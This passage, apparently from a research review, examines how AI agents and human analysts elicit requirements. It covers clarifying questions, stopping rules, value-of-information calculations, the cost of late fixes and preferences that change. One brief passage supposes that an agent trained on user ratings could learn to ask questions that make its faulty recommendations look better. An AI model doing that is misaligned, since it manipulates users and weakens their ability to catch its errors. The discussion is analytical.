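Students who questioned one of the interviewees found far more than students who questioned the other, even though both interviewees were researchers who had studied the same descriptions and agreed to answer fully without volunteering extra details. Language may account for part of this, because one researcher held the interviews in Spanish, his native language, and the other in English. If two people following the same instructions can differ this much, the choice of simulated user in a test of an AI agent could affect the agent's score more than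 the quality of its questions does.

A language model resembles an analyst who knows a little about nearly every field. It can ask whether the law protects any of the old records, a question that a less informed agent would miss. But because most companies sort records by date, it may also assume what "old" means without asking, and never find out that this person sorts them by client.

### What experience does

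Years of experience make less difference than one might expect. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 124 participants, mostly master's students with varying amounts of professional experience. Participants interviewed a researcher about the recycling plant or the messaging system, and the researchers scored the participants' reports as before. The table shows how the score changed with each extra year of one kind of experience, holding the other kinds constant.

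| Kind of experience | Unfamiliar subject (69 people) | Familiar subject (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | +0.5 points | +4.4 points |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Professional work in general | −0.5 | −2.6 |

All four kinds of experience together explained only 2% of the variation in scores for the unfamiliar subject, but 21% for the familiar one. The gain from interviewing experience and the loss from general professional experience both fell just short of statistical significance, with p-values of about 0.08 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

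Aranda and colleagues have weak evidence for the strong benefit they attribute to interviewing experience. They estimated four effects from only 29 people, and only one participant in the familiar-subject studies reported five or more years of interviewing. They also observe that the lowest scores rise with experience, which could mean that practice prevents very poor interviews. But fewer participants had long experience, and a smaller group is less likely to include an extremely low score even if experience makes no difference.

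Earlier research also found little benefit from experience. According to Aranda and colleagues, Pitts and Browne ran an experiment with 54 professional analysts, who averaged 11 years of experience, and found almost no relationship between experience and the number of requirements an analyst elicited. In another experiment, by Agarwal and Tanniru, novices who were given a structured interview to follow did significantly better than experienced interviewers who used an unstructured one.

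Experience might even do harm by making analysts overconfident. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo raise this possibility in *In Search of Requirements Analyst Characteristics that Influence Requirements Elicitation Effectiveness*, after a small study of interviews about the recycling plant. Inexperienced analysts' reports covered 46% of the relevant items, compared with 27% for experienced analysts. But the comparison included only seven people's reports, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers didn't measure confidence. Participants also had a week to write their reports, and the experienced ones may have covered less because their jobs left them less time.

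The same study did find one significant difference. People with computing degrees included 87% of what had come up in their interviews in their requirements, compared with 39% for people with other degrees, even though the two groups' interviews had covered about the same amount and everyone had recordings. The study had too few participants for the exact figures to mean much, but it shows that an analyst can ask a good question, get a useful answer and still leave it out of the requirements. An agent that summarises a long conversation before acting on it could lose information in the same way.

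### How clarifying questions affect the user

A question can also change what people do after answering it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check an AI assistant's work less carefully after it has asked them clarifying questions.

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference that the instructions left open. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but left open whether participants would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it.

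Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each question gave a benefit and a drawback of both options. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance with a language model and assembled them to match the answers. For each participant, one recommendation met every requirement and two broke one requirement each.

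The faulty recommendations still followed any preference the participant had expressed. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might receive a self-installation plan in which the lock took two weeks to arrive. The study therefore tested whether people noticed that a plan broke a fixed requirement, not whether they would notice one that ignored their answers.

| What participants did with a faulty recommendation | No questions | Questions, error in a part they covered | Questions, error in the other part |
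|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |

When the error was in a part that the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions did about as well as people who had answered none. Nearly all the extra errors they accepted were in parts they had already discussed. For this group, the differences between the two kinds of error were statistically significant. Someone who has just said how they want to install a lock may feel that they have dealt with installation, including the deadline.

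Participants who answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Those who answered questions also felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly higher. The reading times exclude the time spent on the questions, so these participants may have done some of their thinking while answering.

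Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions themselves or the better-fitting plans made people less careful. People who had answered questions got plans that suited their preferences, while the others got plans based on randomly chosen preferences. A plan that suits someone gives them less reason to look for faults, even if the assistant worked out their preferences without asking.

Some of the extra acceptance was beneficial, since people accepted 76% of correct recommendations after questions and 61% without them. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, at 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations in general, without making them noticeably worse at telling good ones from bad ones.

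Whether asking questions is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces errors. Overall, people accepted 52% of faulty recommendations after being asked questions, compared with 39% without questions. If those rates held elsewhere, an assistant's questions would have to cut its rate of faulty recommendations by a quarter to keep accepted errors from rising. Questions may not prevent errors about things they don't cover. For example, asking about a preference may not prevent an error about a deadline.

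The rates may not hold elsewhere, because two thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty and no participant was affected by the result. People planning their own trip might check more carefully. Still, the finding matters for any system that relies on users to catch its mistakes. REVOIR, for instance, does not account for users who check less after answering a question.

### Which remedies have evidence

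Asking in writing has the most direct support of the proposed ways to reduce these distortions. Appan and Browne's 2012 experiment compared surveys with interviews and found less distortion in the surveys. It is unclear how far this applies to a chatbot. A chat is written, but it is also a conversation, and a friendly assistant that sounds well informed might be as hard to contradict as an analyst. A plain form would be closer to the experiment's surveys, but it could not follow up on unexpected answers.

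Asking open questions first should help because the person can describe what they know before the agent says anything that might replace it. But this would protect only the first answers, since the agent could still introduce a false fact in its next question. Because of retrieval-induced forgetting, the person may also forget some topics if the agent explores one in depth before they have listed the others. It would therefore make sense to ask for a full list of topics before discussing any in detail, but the experiments described here didn't compare that order with others.

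Research on eyewitnesses clearly supports neutral wording, and the records calculation shows how much it could help. "Delete or archive?" puts less pressure on the person than "Shall I delete them?" But even when the questions were balanced, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people missed more errors in the parts of the plan that the questions had covered.

A second questioner might notice what the first has taken for granted. Hadar and colleagues recommend teams that combine analysts who know the field with analysts who don't, but they didn't test such teams. The closest evidence is a brainstorming experiment by Niknafs and Berry, which Aranda and colleagues describe in their study of domain knowledge. Among its 19 groups of three, those that included someone who didn't know the subject produced more ideas. When Niknafs extended the research to 40 groups, the effect was no longer statistically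 significant.

A developer could easily add a second questioner by having another copy of the model talk to the person without seeing the first conversation. That copy wouldn't inherit a misunderstanding about the files from before 2020, but it would still share any assumptions that both copies learned in training. The person would also have to answer some questions twice.

Reading answers back is a common way to catch misunderstandings, but it works only if people notice the errors, and they often don't. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that factually contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. If an agent reads back a false claim that it introduced, it also exposes the person to that claim a second time.

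Zheng and colleagues suggest more active checks. An assistant could ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements, or show which requirements it has checked and which it has assumed. It could also check its work more thoroughly in the parts it has asked about, where users are likely to be less careful. They haven't tested these ideas, but they cite earlier research in which prompting people to think harder about an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it. People liked those systems less, however.

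An agent can at least keep what the person said separate from what it concluded. When asking about the old records, it could say, "You told me you hardly ever open files from before 2020. Which ones do you still open?" This repeats the person's own words and makes it easy for them to mention the 2018 contract.

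## When to stop asking

After learning about the 2018 contract, the agent could keep asking about invoices, payroll and folder names. In theory, it should stop when no further question would help enough to justify the burden on the person. Analysts rarely calculate this and instead use simpler tests, called stopping rules, to decide when they have learned enough. An AI agent can use similar tests.

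### Four stopping rules

*Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* (Pitts and Browne, 1998) cites evidence that people don't follow stopping rules based on the economic value of information, which is hard to work out mentally. It describes four rules people may use instead, drawn mainly from work on decision-making by Nickles, Curley and Benson. The last column gives the closest matching rule for an agent, inferred from how each rule works.

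| Rule | The analyst stops when | Closest rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list has an answer | Checklist |
| Representational stability | Their picture of the problem no longer changes | Stable belief: the probabilities of the intents barely move |
| Magnitude threshold | They feel sure that they know enough | Entropy threshold: uncertainty falls below a set number of bits |
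| Difference threshold | The last answer added too little | Marginal value: the last answer barely raised the expected reward |

Each rule can fail in its own way. In the records example, the agent had 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether to delete or archive, and 1 bit about a folder name that the person didn't care about. If it asked only when its uncertainty was above 0.75 bits, it would ask about the folder name but not about deletion.

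A belief can look stable because the recent questions were all about something else. An analyst who spends half an hour on invoices may have a settled picture of invoices but know nothing about payroll. The difference threshold has a similar weakness because it estimates the next question's value from the last answer, whereas the value-of-information calculation evaluates the next question directly. A checklist doesn't depend on the questioner's confidence, but it misses any topic that nobody put on it.

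### How the rules performed

Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, studied 54 practising analysts in a laboratory. The analysts thought aloud while gathering requirements for an online grocery shop, and stopped when they thought they had enough to draw the design diagrams. Browne and Pitts wrote a companion paper that year on stopping in design problems.

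A general feeling of knowing enough, called the magnitude threshold, was the poorest guide to when to stop. Analysts who used a mental list or a difference threshold found more requirements than those who relied on this feeling, and they went into more depth than analysts who used either of the other two rules. The difference threshold also produced better requirements than the magnitude threshold.

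More experienced analysts tended to use either the mental list, one of the better rules, or the magnitude threshold, the worst one. Less experienced analysts preferred the difference threshold and representational stability. The experienced analysts' mix of good and bad rules may help explain why experience was almost unrelated to the number of requirements these analysts found.

The comparison doesn't prove that changing an analyst's rule would change the result, because analysts chose their own rules and the researchers identified them afterwards. An analyst who starts with a good mental list may simply know more about grocery shopping.

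People also change rules to suit the task. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, had 124 students search the web for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, repeating a 2007 study by Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe. About half the students used a mental list for the television (54%) and the job (50%), but only 6% did for the map, where 57% stopped when they felt they had enough. The researchers inferred the rules from students' written explanations, and the three people who classified these agreed only moderately at first. But the 2007 study found much the same pattern. If analysts behave like these students, they rely on the feeling of having enough, the weakest rule, in unfamiliar fields, where they are most likely to have missed something.

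### Early stopping and prompts to continue

When the analysts in the grocery experiment stopped, they had found requirements in only 57% of the categories considered important. Some of the gaps may not have mattered, since a questioner stops too early only if another answer would have been worth the effort. Still, people are poor judges of how much they have missed. In Dostert and Kelly's 2009 experiment on online searching, participants had found about 7% of the relevant documents when they stopped, but typically believed they had found 51–60%.

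In 1998, Pitts and Browne proposed prompting analysts to keep asking questions. In their experiment, a user read prepared answers from cards, and analysts asked questions until they were satisfied. Half then reconsidered the task with ordinary question words such as "who" and "why". The rest received prompts, based on the ways people argue, to look for causes and analogies, build scenarios, give examples and think of counterarguments. For the old records, a scenario prompt might be "It is March and the auditor has arrived. Which files do you need?"

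The paper is weak evidence that the prompts work. Its abstract reports that they reduced premature stopping, but its results section contains no figures, only a promise of an analysis by May 1998. Browne and Rogich's later experiment, in which theory-based prompts did best, is stronger evidence. But it compared ways of questioning people from the start, so it didn't test whether a prompt helps once the analyst is ready to end the interview.

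An agent could apply such prompts to itself without taking up anyone's time. Before acting, it could write a short scenario in which the planned deletion goes wrong, and ask another question only if the scenario reveals a risk worth asking about.

### Why looking one question ahead stops too soon

An agent that calculates the value of each question can also stop too early. Suppose the person has agreed to an archive. They may want it sorted by client or by year, with invoices in the same folders or kept separately, and the four combinations are equally likely. The arrangement they want scores 10, and any other scores 0 because they would have to redo it. The agent could instead leave the files in one searchable list, which scores 6 whichever arrangement they want.

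The agent can ask "Do you look files up by client?" and "Do you want the invoices kept apart?", and each answer halves the number of possibilities.

| Answers received | Combinations left | Expected reward of best guess | Reward of searchable list | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

One answer raises the value of the best guess only to 5, which is still worse than the list, so neither question is worth anything on its own. Together they are worth 4. If asking each one subtracts 1.5, asking both leaves the person better off by 1, but an agent that looks only one question ahead will ask neither. The questions about deletion and the law also had value only when asked together.

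Some of the cruder rules do better here. An agent with a two-item checklist would ask both questions. So would one that asks until its uncertainty is close to zero, because the answers reduce it from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0. But an agent that judges the last answer by its effect on the reward would stop after the first answer, because it had no effect.

The short-sighted agent can sometimes make progress by asking about one exact combination, such as "Do you want it sorted by client, with the invoices kept apart?" The user has a 25% chance of saying yes, which would raise the reward to 10, so this question is worth 1 by itself. If each question reduces the reward by less than 1, the agent will ask it and continue from there, needing 2.25 questions on average instead of 2. If each question reduces the reward by between 1 and 2, the agent stops asking, even though a two-question plan would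 have increased its net reward.

Looking further ahead solves the problem but requires much more computation. With five candidate questions and five possible replies to each, an agent has to consider 25 replies to look one question ahead and another 625 to look two ahead. REVOIR avoids the extra computation by looking only one question ahead.

An easier remedy is to combine the questions. The agent can list the four arrangements in one message and ask the person to pick one. That question is worth 4, which exceeds the 1.5 deducted for asking, so even a short-sighted agent would ask it. But the message takes longer to read, and with five yes-or-no details instead of two, it would have to list 32 arrangements.

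### The cost of asking and the cost of a late fix

In a software project, an interview takes stakeholders away from their work. The analyst has to prepare for it and write it up, and the programmers may have to wait for the result. Long questioning also tires people, who may then answer carelessly. In the original records example, careless answers were enough to make "Delete or archive?" worthless. So the same question could be worth asking at the start of a conversation and useless at the end.

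Analysts have long justified these costs by pointing to the expense of fixing mistakes late. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a 1988 report by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio that a requirements defect could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use.

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that a good design can lower the ratio even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small parts of the program. They also estimated that projects spend 40–50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and named hastily specified requirements as a major source. They didn't count every late change as avoidable, since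 some requirements emerge only when people try a prototype.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems did not consistently or substantially take more effort to resolve in later phases. The paper also traced the older claim that later fixes take more effort, and nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. The book's evidence came from large systems of the 1970s at four companies, and nobody can check the original data anymore. Programmers at that time still used punch cards, and modern tools make it much easier to change existing code.

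The older figures may still be right for some projects. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly makes teams record their work more carefully and doesn't change a project much. Boehm and Basili, however, report that combining it with a related method for individual programmers can cut defects tenfold or more in some organisations. If so, these projects may have been unusually disciplined, and late fixes may be harder elsewhere. The definition of the effect was also demanding, since a late problem counted as much harder to fix only if the effort in that phase exceeded the total for all the earlier phases.

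How much a questioner should ask depends heavily on the size of the ratio. If a question takes 1 unit of effort and always prevents a misunderstanding that would otherwise take r units to correct, asking saves effort on average when the chance of a misunderstanding is above 1/r. The last row uses NASA figures that Menzies and colleagues cite for certain noncritical defects, which took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

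| Situation | Late cost relative to early cost | Ask if the chance of a misunderstanding is above |
|---|---|---|
| Typical figure from 2001 | 100 | 1% |
| Small, noncritical systems | 5 | 20% |
| Certain NASA defects | 1.25 | 80% |

This is a simplification, because the software studies compared early repairs with late ones, not questions with repairs. They also measured the work of fixing a problem but not the harm it did before anyone noticed. For an agent, that work and that harm can be very different. A language model can rewrite a travel plan in seconds, so the main burden of a mistake is the person's effort in spotting and explaining it. But no amount of work will bring back a permanently deleted file. An agent should therefore judge how reversible each action is, and software history gives it little reason to assume that late corrections always take a lot of work.

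### PACT's price for a question

AI researchers have to put a number on the burden of asking before they can tell whether an agent asks too much. Some earlier methods subtract a fixed penalty for each question, and REVOIR charges for long messages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, posted in May, instead divide the agent's success by a measure of how often it asks:

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

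They tested this on a household robot in a simulation spanning several days, each with 12 hourly steps. At each step, the robot watches what a simulated person is doing, infers their goal, and then infers what help they need. It can ask about either before acting if it has questions left in its budget. It stores the answers and can use them on later days.

Three invented robots illustrate how the measure works.

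| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per step | Clarification utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask when unsure | 84% | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Always ask | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Here the robot that asks selectively scores highest, and one that always asks scores lowest despite never making a mistake. A robot that is right more than half the time without asking will always outscore one that asks a question at every step. One more question raises the utility only if it adds more successful steps, on average, than the robot's current utility. A question with a 50% chance of turning a failure into a success would raise the score of a robot at 0.4 and lower the score of a robot at 0.6. The penalty for each question grows with the robot's utility, although the person's effort in answering is the same.

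In the experiments, robots that could ask questions generally did better than robots that couldn't, but asking more questions didn't always bring a better return. A version that learned when to ask from a few examples was highly accurate on tasks but asked the most questions. The main version used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and reached strong accuracy with fewer questions. Its rewards covered sequences of decisions, so in principle it could learn to ask a question that helps only later. This is another way to avoid the short-sightedness in the archive example, and it matters more when an answer about someone's breakfast can help every morning that week.

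Another version, which based its questions on uncertainty, had high clarification utility on several later days but lower average task accuracy than the best versions. A robot that helps less and asks less can therefore get a high score. Whether such a robot is better depends on the person and on the mistakes it makes. PACT's tests marked each step only as right or wrong, so bringing the wrong cup would count the same as bringing the wrong medicine.

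He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally, whether it concerns the person's overall aim or a single object. Testing with simulated people may also overstate how useful asking would be in a home. When the robot asked about an intent, the simulator replaced the robot's guess with the true intent, so no answer was careless or mistaken. The researchers cite evidence that the simulated daily routines resemble those of real people, but this doesn't show how a real person would react to being asked several times a day what they are doing.

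### How many questions people tolerate

A few studies with real people give some idea of how much of a burden questions are. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who answered two questions before each recommendation rated the recommendations about as useful as the other group did (5.6 and 5.4 on average) and about as demanding to evaluate (3.6 and 3.8). Neither difference was statistically significant, so two short questions per decision didn't visibly lower people's opinion of the result. But the second rating covered only the effort of evaluating a recommendation, not of answering the questions, and the study didn't test more than two questions per recommendation.

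People's ratings are also a doubtful guide to whether the questions helped. Participants who had answered questions rated faulty recommendations 0.28 points higher for usefulness when the error was in a part the questions had covered. An agent that learned from such ratings could start asking questions that make its mistakes look better.

The limit may be much higher when each answer takes little thought. In the coffee robot study, participants each made 80 comparisons across the four versions of the robot and still reported a low workload on average. But they had agreed to spend a session making comparisons, unlike someone who wants a folder tidied before lunch.

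Letting people leave measures their patience more directly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, trains an assistant with a simulated impatient user, then tests it on people who can stop whenever they like. Each participant sees a picture and writes a description from which an image generator should recreate it. The assistant then asks up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the system generates the image only when the questions end.

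The researchers offered a bonus for good results so that people wouldn't click straight through to the end. The bonus makes the task more like one in which the person cares about the outcome, but the number of questions people answer then depends on the size of the bonus. Participants also can't see the image while they are answering, so they have to guess whether another answer would improve it. If an assistant showed a draft after every few questions, people might be more patient, or they might be satisfied sooner.

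### What a fixed price leaves out

A system that assigns every question the same penalty counts "Yes or no?" and "How does your department handle contracts?" as equally burdensome. It also ignores whether the person answered the same question last week, and whether they find questions tedious or enjoy thinking through the options.

It also assumes that the person will keep answering for as long as the agent is willing to ask. If each question made one person in ten give up, only about a fifth would still be there after 15 questions. When a question drove someone away, the agent would lose every answer they would have given later, as well as the effort spent on that question.

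This changes which question the agent should ask first. In the archive example, suppose the person will certainly answer one question and may or may not answer another. Asking whether they look files up by client is worth nothing unless they also answer the question about invoices, while asking about one exact combination is worth 1 even if they answer nothing more. If the agent can ask at most two questions and we ignore the burden of asking, it should start with the exact combination when the chance of a second answer is below one in three, and with the question about clients otherwise. Better still, it could show all four arrangements in one message, which is worth 4 even if the person answers nothing else.

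## When wants change

An agent that has stopped asking questions still has to decide how long to rely on the answers. Someone who told it in January to delete the old records may say in March that they want to keep them. At least four things could explain the difference.

| What happened | What the person might say in March |
|---|---|
| The want was always there but surfaced late | "I've always needed the invoices for the auditor. I thought you knew." |
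| The want formed during the conversation | "I had no opinion until you asked how I look things up." |
| The world changed | "We have a new client who expects ten years of records." |
| The questioner caused the want | "I was happy to delete them until you kept warning me about it." |

If the want surfaced late, the agent was wrong in January, and anything else it concluded from that conversation is suspect. If the world changed, the January answer was right at the time, and the agent only needs to change what it does next. If the want formed during the conversation, the agent could not have discovered it beforehand. And if the agent caused the want, satisfying it is poor evidence that the agent helped.

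Whether a software requirement counts as new can decide who pays for it. *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers* (Jones, 2000) draws on the consultant Capers Jones's work as an expert witness in lawsuits over software contracts. The most common root cause of these disputes was a requirement that the client had added or changed after signing. Clients thought the original agreement should cover it, and contractors wanted separate payment.

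### How fast requirements change

Jones measures a program's size in function points, which are based on its inputs, outputs, inquiries, files and interfaces. If a project has 1,000 function points when the requirements are first complete and 1,120 at delivery a year later, its requirements have grown by an average of 1% of their original size per month. The table gives Jones's averages, which come with a warning about a high margin of error.

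| Type of software | Monthly growth in requirements |
|---|---|
| Contract or outsourced | 1.0% |
| Information systems | 1.5% |
| Systems software | 2.0% |
| Military | 2.0% |
| Civilian government | 2.5% |
| Commercial | 3.5% |

Jones's later figures are similar. *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (Jones, 2011) gives a range from under 1% to over 4% a month during development, then growth of 4% to 15% a year for as long as people use the software. *Conflict and Litigation Between Clients and Developers* (Jones, 2023) puts new and changed requirements at 1% to 3% of the original total each month, for up to a year.

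An agent can't use these rates as the chance that a particular want will change. They measure net growth, so a project could grow by 2% a month while every original requirement stayed the same. They also miss changes that don't affect the project's size, such as a new layout for a report. In several of the lawsuits, Jones estimated about twice as much of this "churn" as growth.

*Scope Creep or Embrace Change* counted changes more directly. In this survey, *Scope Creep or Embrace Change* (2018), 70 software professionals described their last completed project with a budget above €100,000. In 43% of the projects, the team had added, removed or altered more than 30% of the requirements along the way. Respondents could give several reasons:

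- 78% said the team had learned more about the client's needs during the project;
- 27% blamed insufficient analysis at the start;
- 16% pointed to external changes, although the paper's separate figures for agile and other projects imply about 21%.

So a change in the world was the least common of these reasons. "Learning" covers both wants that surfaced late and wants that formed along the way, and the survey had no question about whether the developers had given the client the idea.

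Projects whose requirements change more tend to go worse. Zowghi and Nurmuliani found in a 2002 survey that requirements volatility had a significant effect on schedule and cost overruns. According to Jones, requirements typically change by less than 1% a month in successful large projects and by more than 2% in unsuccessful ones. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change* cites another study that linked more change to less reliable, harder-to-use products.

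Changing requirements may not have caused all of this trouble, because hasty early analysis could produce both the changes and the overruns. Jones argues that vendors who blame clients for late changes have often gathered the requirements badly. Jones estimates that good methods can keep later additions below 10% of the original requirements, while in the worst cases they exceed 50%. If so, many of the changes companies record are wants that an analyst could have found earlier.

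### Thirty analysts and one customer

An experiment in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022) shows how much a questioner can add. A research assistant played a summer camp administrator who wanted software to run the camp. He first studied about 50 user stories, which are one-sentence requirements written from a user's point of view. These represented the customer's initial ideas. In one, the administrator asks for a way to add campers and keep track of each one.

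Fifty-eight master's students then acted as analysts. Each interviewed him for 15 minutes, spent two weeks on notes, diagrams or mock-ups, and interviewed him for another 15 minutes. He kept to the prepared stories where he could and answered freely where they didn't help. Each student then wrote 50 to 60 user stories, and the researchers compared the work of 30 randomly chosen students with the original list.

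On average, only about a third of a student's stories could be fully traced to the customer's initial ideas (95% confidence interval: 30% to 38%). Between 54% and 62% added something new to a subject the customer already had in mind, and between 12% and 20% introduced a new subject. The shares overlap slightly because a story could count in two categories.

The range of 30% to 38% describes the average, but individual students varied much more. Debnath, Spoletini and Ferrari report a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in *From Ideas to Expressed Needs*, the conference version of the study, so shares of 23% or 45% were not unusual. The students also disagreed about what mattered. Registering campers and managing their profiles made up 64% of the customer's list, but 6% to 55% of each student's. The researchers conclude that a different analyst might have led to a different system.

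Some of the additions seem to reflect the students' own tastes. The customer's only social media idea was that parents could share photos of their child. *From Ideas to Expressed Needs* reports that more than 65% of the students added a social feed or posting after asking him about the subject. Only about a quarter covered consent forms, which were on his list, and they did so marginally. Sixteen of the 30 students imagined the campers as users, although many campers are too young to have a phone.

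Other additions were probably improvements. Sixteen students added requirements for security or privacy, which customers often don't think to mention. One wrote that a government employee should be able to see equipment safety records. Nobody had discussed this in the interviews, but a real camp administrator would probably have known about government inspections.

After the interviews, the students looked at five or more similar apps and wrote roughly 20 more stories. On average, 28% to 42% of these were on subjects the student hadn't covered before. Thirteen students added maps or directions. A language model has been trained on text about many apps, so it may make similar additions without looking anything up.

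Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together. Their experiment is good evidence of this for the documents, but it is weaker evidence about what the customer wanted, because it had no step in which he accepted or rejected the additions. The man who played him saw finished stories only as one of the researchers who compared them with the original list. The required number of stories may also have led some students to pad their lists. The one-third figure is a share of what the students wrote, so it doesn't show how many of the customer's ideas they left out.

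### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have a more general reason to doubt that people have settled wants before they are asked about them. In an experiment published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their preference depended on whether they were asked to choose between the bets or to price them.

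Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than recalling ones they already had. This view is most plausible for unfamiliar choices. Most people already know they don't want to lose the payroll files, but someone who has never organised an archive may have no preference between sorting it by client and sorting it by year.

An agent that assumes a fixed intent will misread constructed preferences. Suppose a person tells an agent that uses the logistic choice formula that they prefer the safer of two bets, then puts a higher price on the riskier one. The agent will treat the conflict as random error and lower its estimate of how reliably the person chooses. But the person may be consistent, choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher every time. More questions of both kinds would not settle which bet they "really"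 prefer.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. The paper argues that people build preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and differ between contexts. If what someone wants in January conflicts with what they want in March, it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to be aligned with "their preferences".

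They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people affected would have to agree on those standards. They accept that learning a reward function can still work for narrow tasks. In the records example, a good human assistant told to delete ten years of accounts would probably mention the March audit before deleting anything, whatever the person preferred that day.

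The standard requires an agent to be careful with irreversible requests and to respect a change of mind, but it doesn't specify what a particular person wants. A good assistant still has to find out, for example, whether this person looks files up by client.

### Reflective dialogue

If people construct preferences while answering, an agent could help them do it well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system built around this idea. The system learns in four steps what one person means by a value such as "respectful".

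1. The system shows the person a varied set of examples of an agent's behaviour, and the person says whether each is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they could consider. The person responds, and if their view has changed they can go through the examples again.
3. The system picks the new example it is least sure how to classify and asks about that.
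4. The language model then judges further cases, using the whole conversation as its guide.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game treated its neighbours respectfully. The system matched their judgments with a balanced accuracy of 68% (guessing would score 50%). A version without the reflective step reached 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the system scored 65% with the reflective step and 53% without it. Both studies used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026.

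People's time was sometimes better spent labelling examples than reflecting. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person scored 79%, well above the dialogue system, which had only six. In the apple game, where people disagreed more about what counted as respectful, the same kind of network scored 59%.

The comparison is flawed because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Several people in the apple study said the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect meant. If so, the system was partly predicting views it had helped to form, while the version without reflection had no record of the conversation that formed them. The nine-point gain could come from better understanding, from influence, or from both. To separate the two, Blair and colleagues would also have needed labels from before the dialogue, and perhaps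 from a week later to see whether the new views lasted.

A change of view during reflection isn't necessarily bad. A person who realises that respect includes picking up litter may feel they understand their own values better. Someone who adopts whatever feature the model happens to mention has gained much less, but the transcript may look the same. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by giving similar people different suggestions. If each group ended up with the view suggested to it, the preferences would be coming from the dialogue.

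### How long an answer stays good

Changes in the world are easier to put into the mathematics. The agent treats the intent as something that can move, and lets its confidence in an old answer decay. In the records example, write p for the probability that the person wants deletion, and h for the chance that their want switches in a given month, in either direction. A month later the probability is

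p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × h.

Suppose the person has just said "delete" and the agent is 95% sure this is what they want. It also assumes a 2% chance each month that the person will change their mind. The rewards are the same as in the original example, so the agent should delete only while it is at least about 93% sure.

| Months since the answer | Probability that deletion is wanted | Expected reward of deleting | Expected reward of archiving | Value of asking again |
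|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 7.5 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 93.2% | 6.6 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 5.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 85.2% | 2.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 77.6% | −1.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

By the second month the agent should archive, even though nothing suggests the user has changed their mind and the user is still much more likely to want deletion. The values in the last column are for a reliable answer and leave out the burden of asking. If that burden is a penalty of 3, the agent shouldn't ask again on the day of the answer, but it should after a month.

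Asking again becomes more useful as the chance that the person wants an archive grows, until that chance is high enough that the agent would archive without asking. After that, further increases make the question less useful.

How long an agent can rely on an answer also depends on what it would do with it. If the agent could restore deleted files from a bin, as in the earlier variation, it would need to be only 56% sure before deleting them, and the same answer would justify deletion for more than four years. An agent that gave every stored answer the same expiry date would ask too often about trivial matters and too rarely about dangerous ones.

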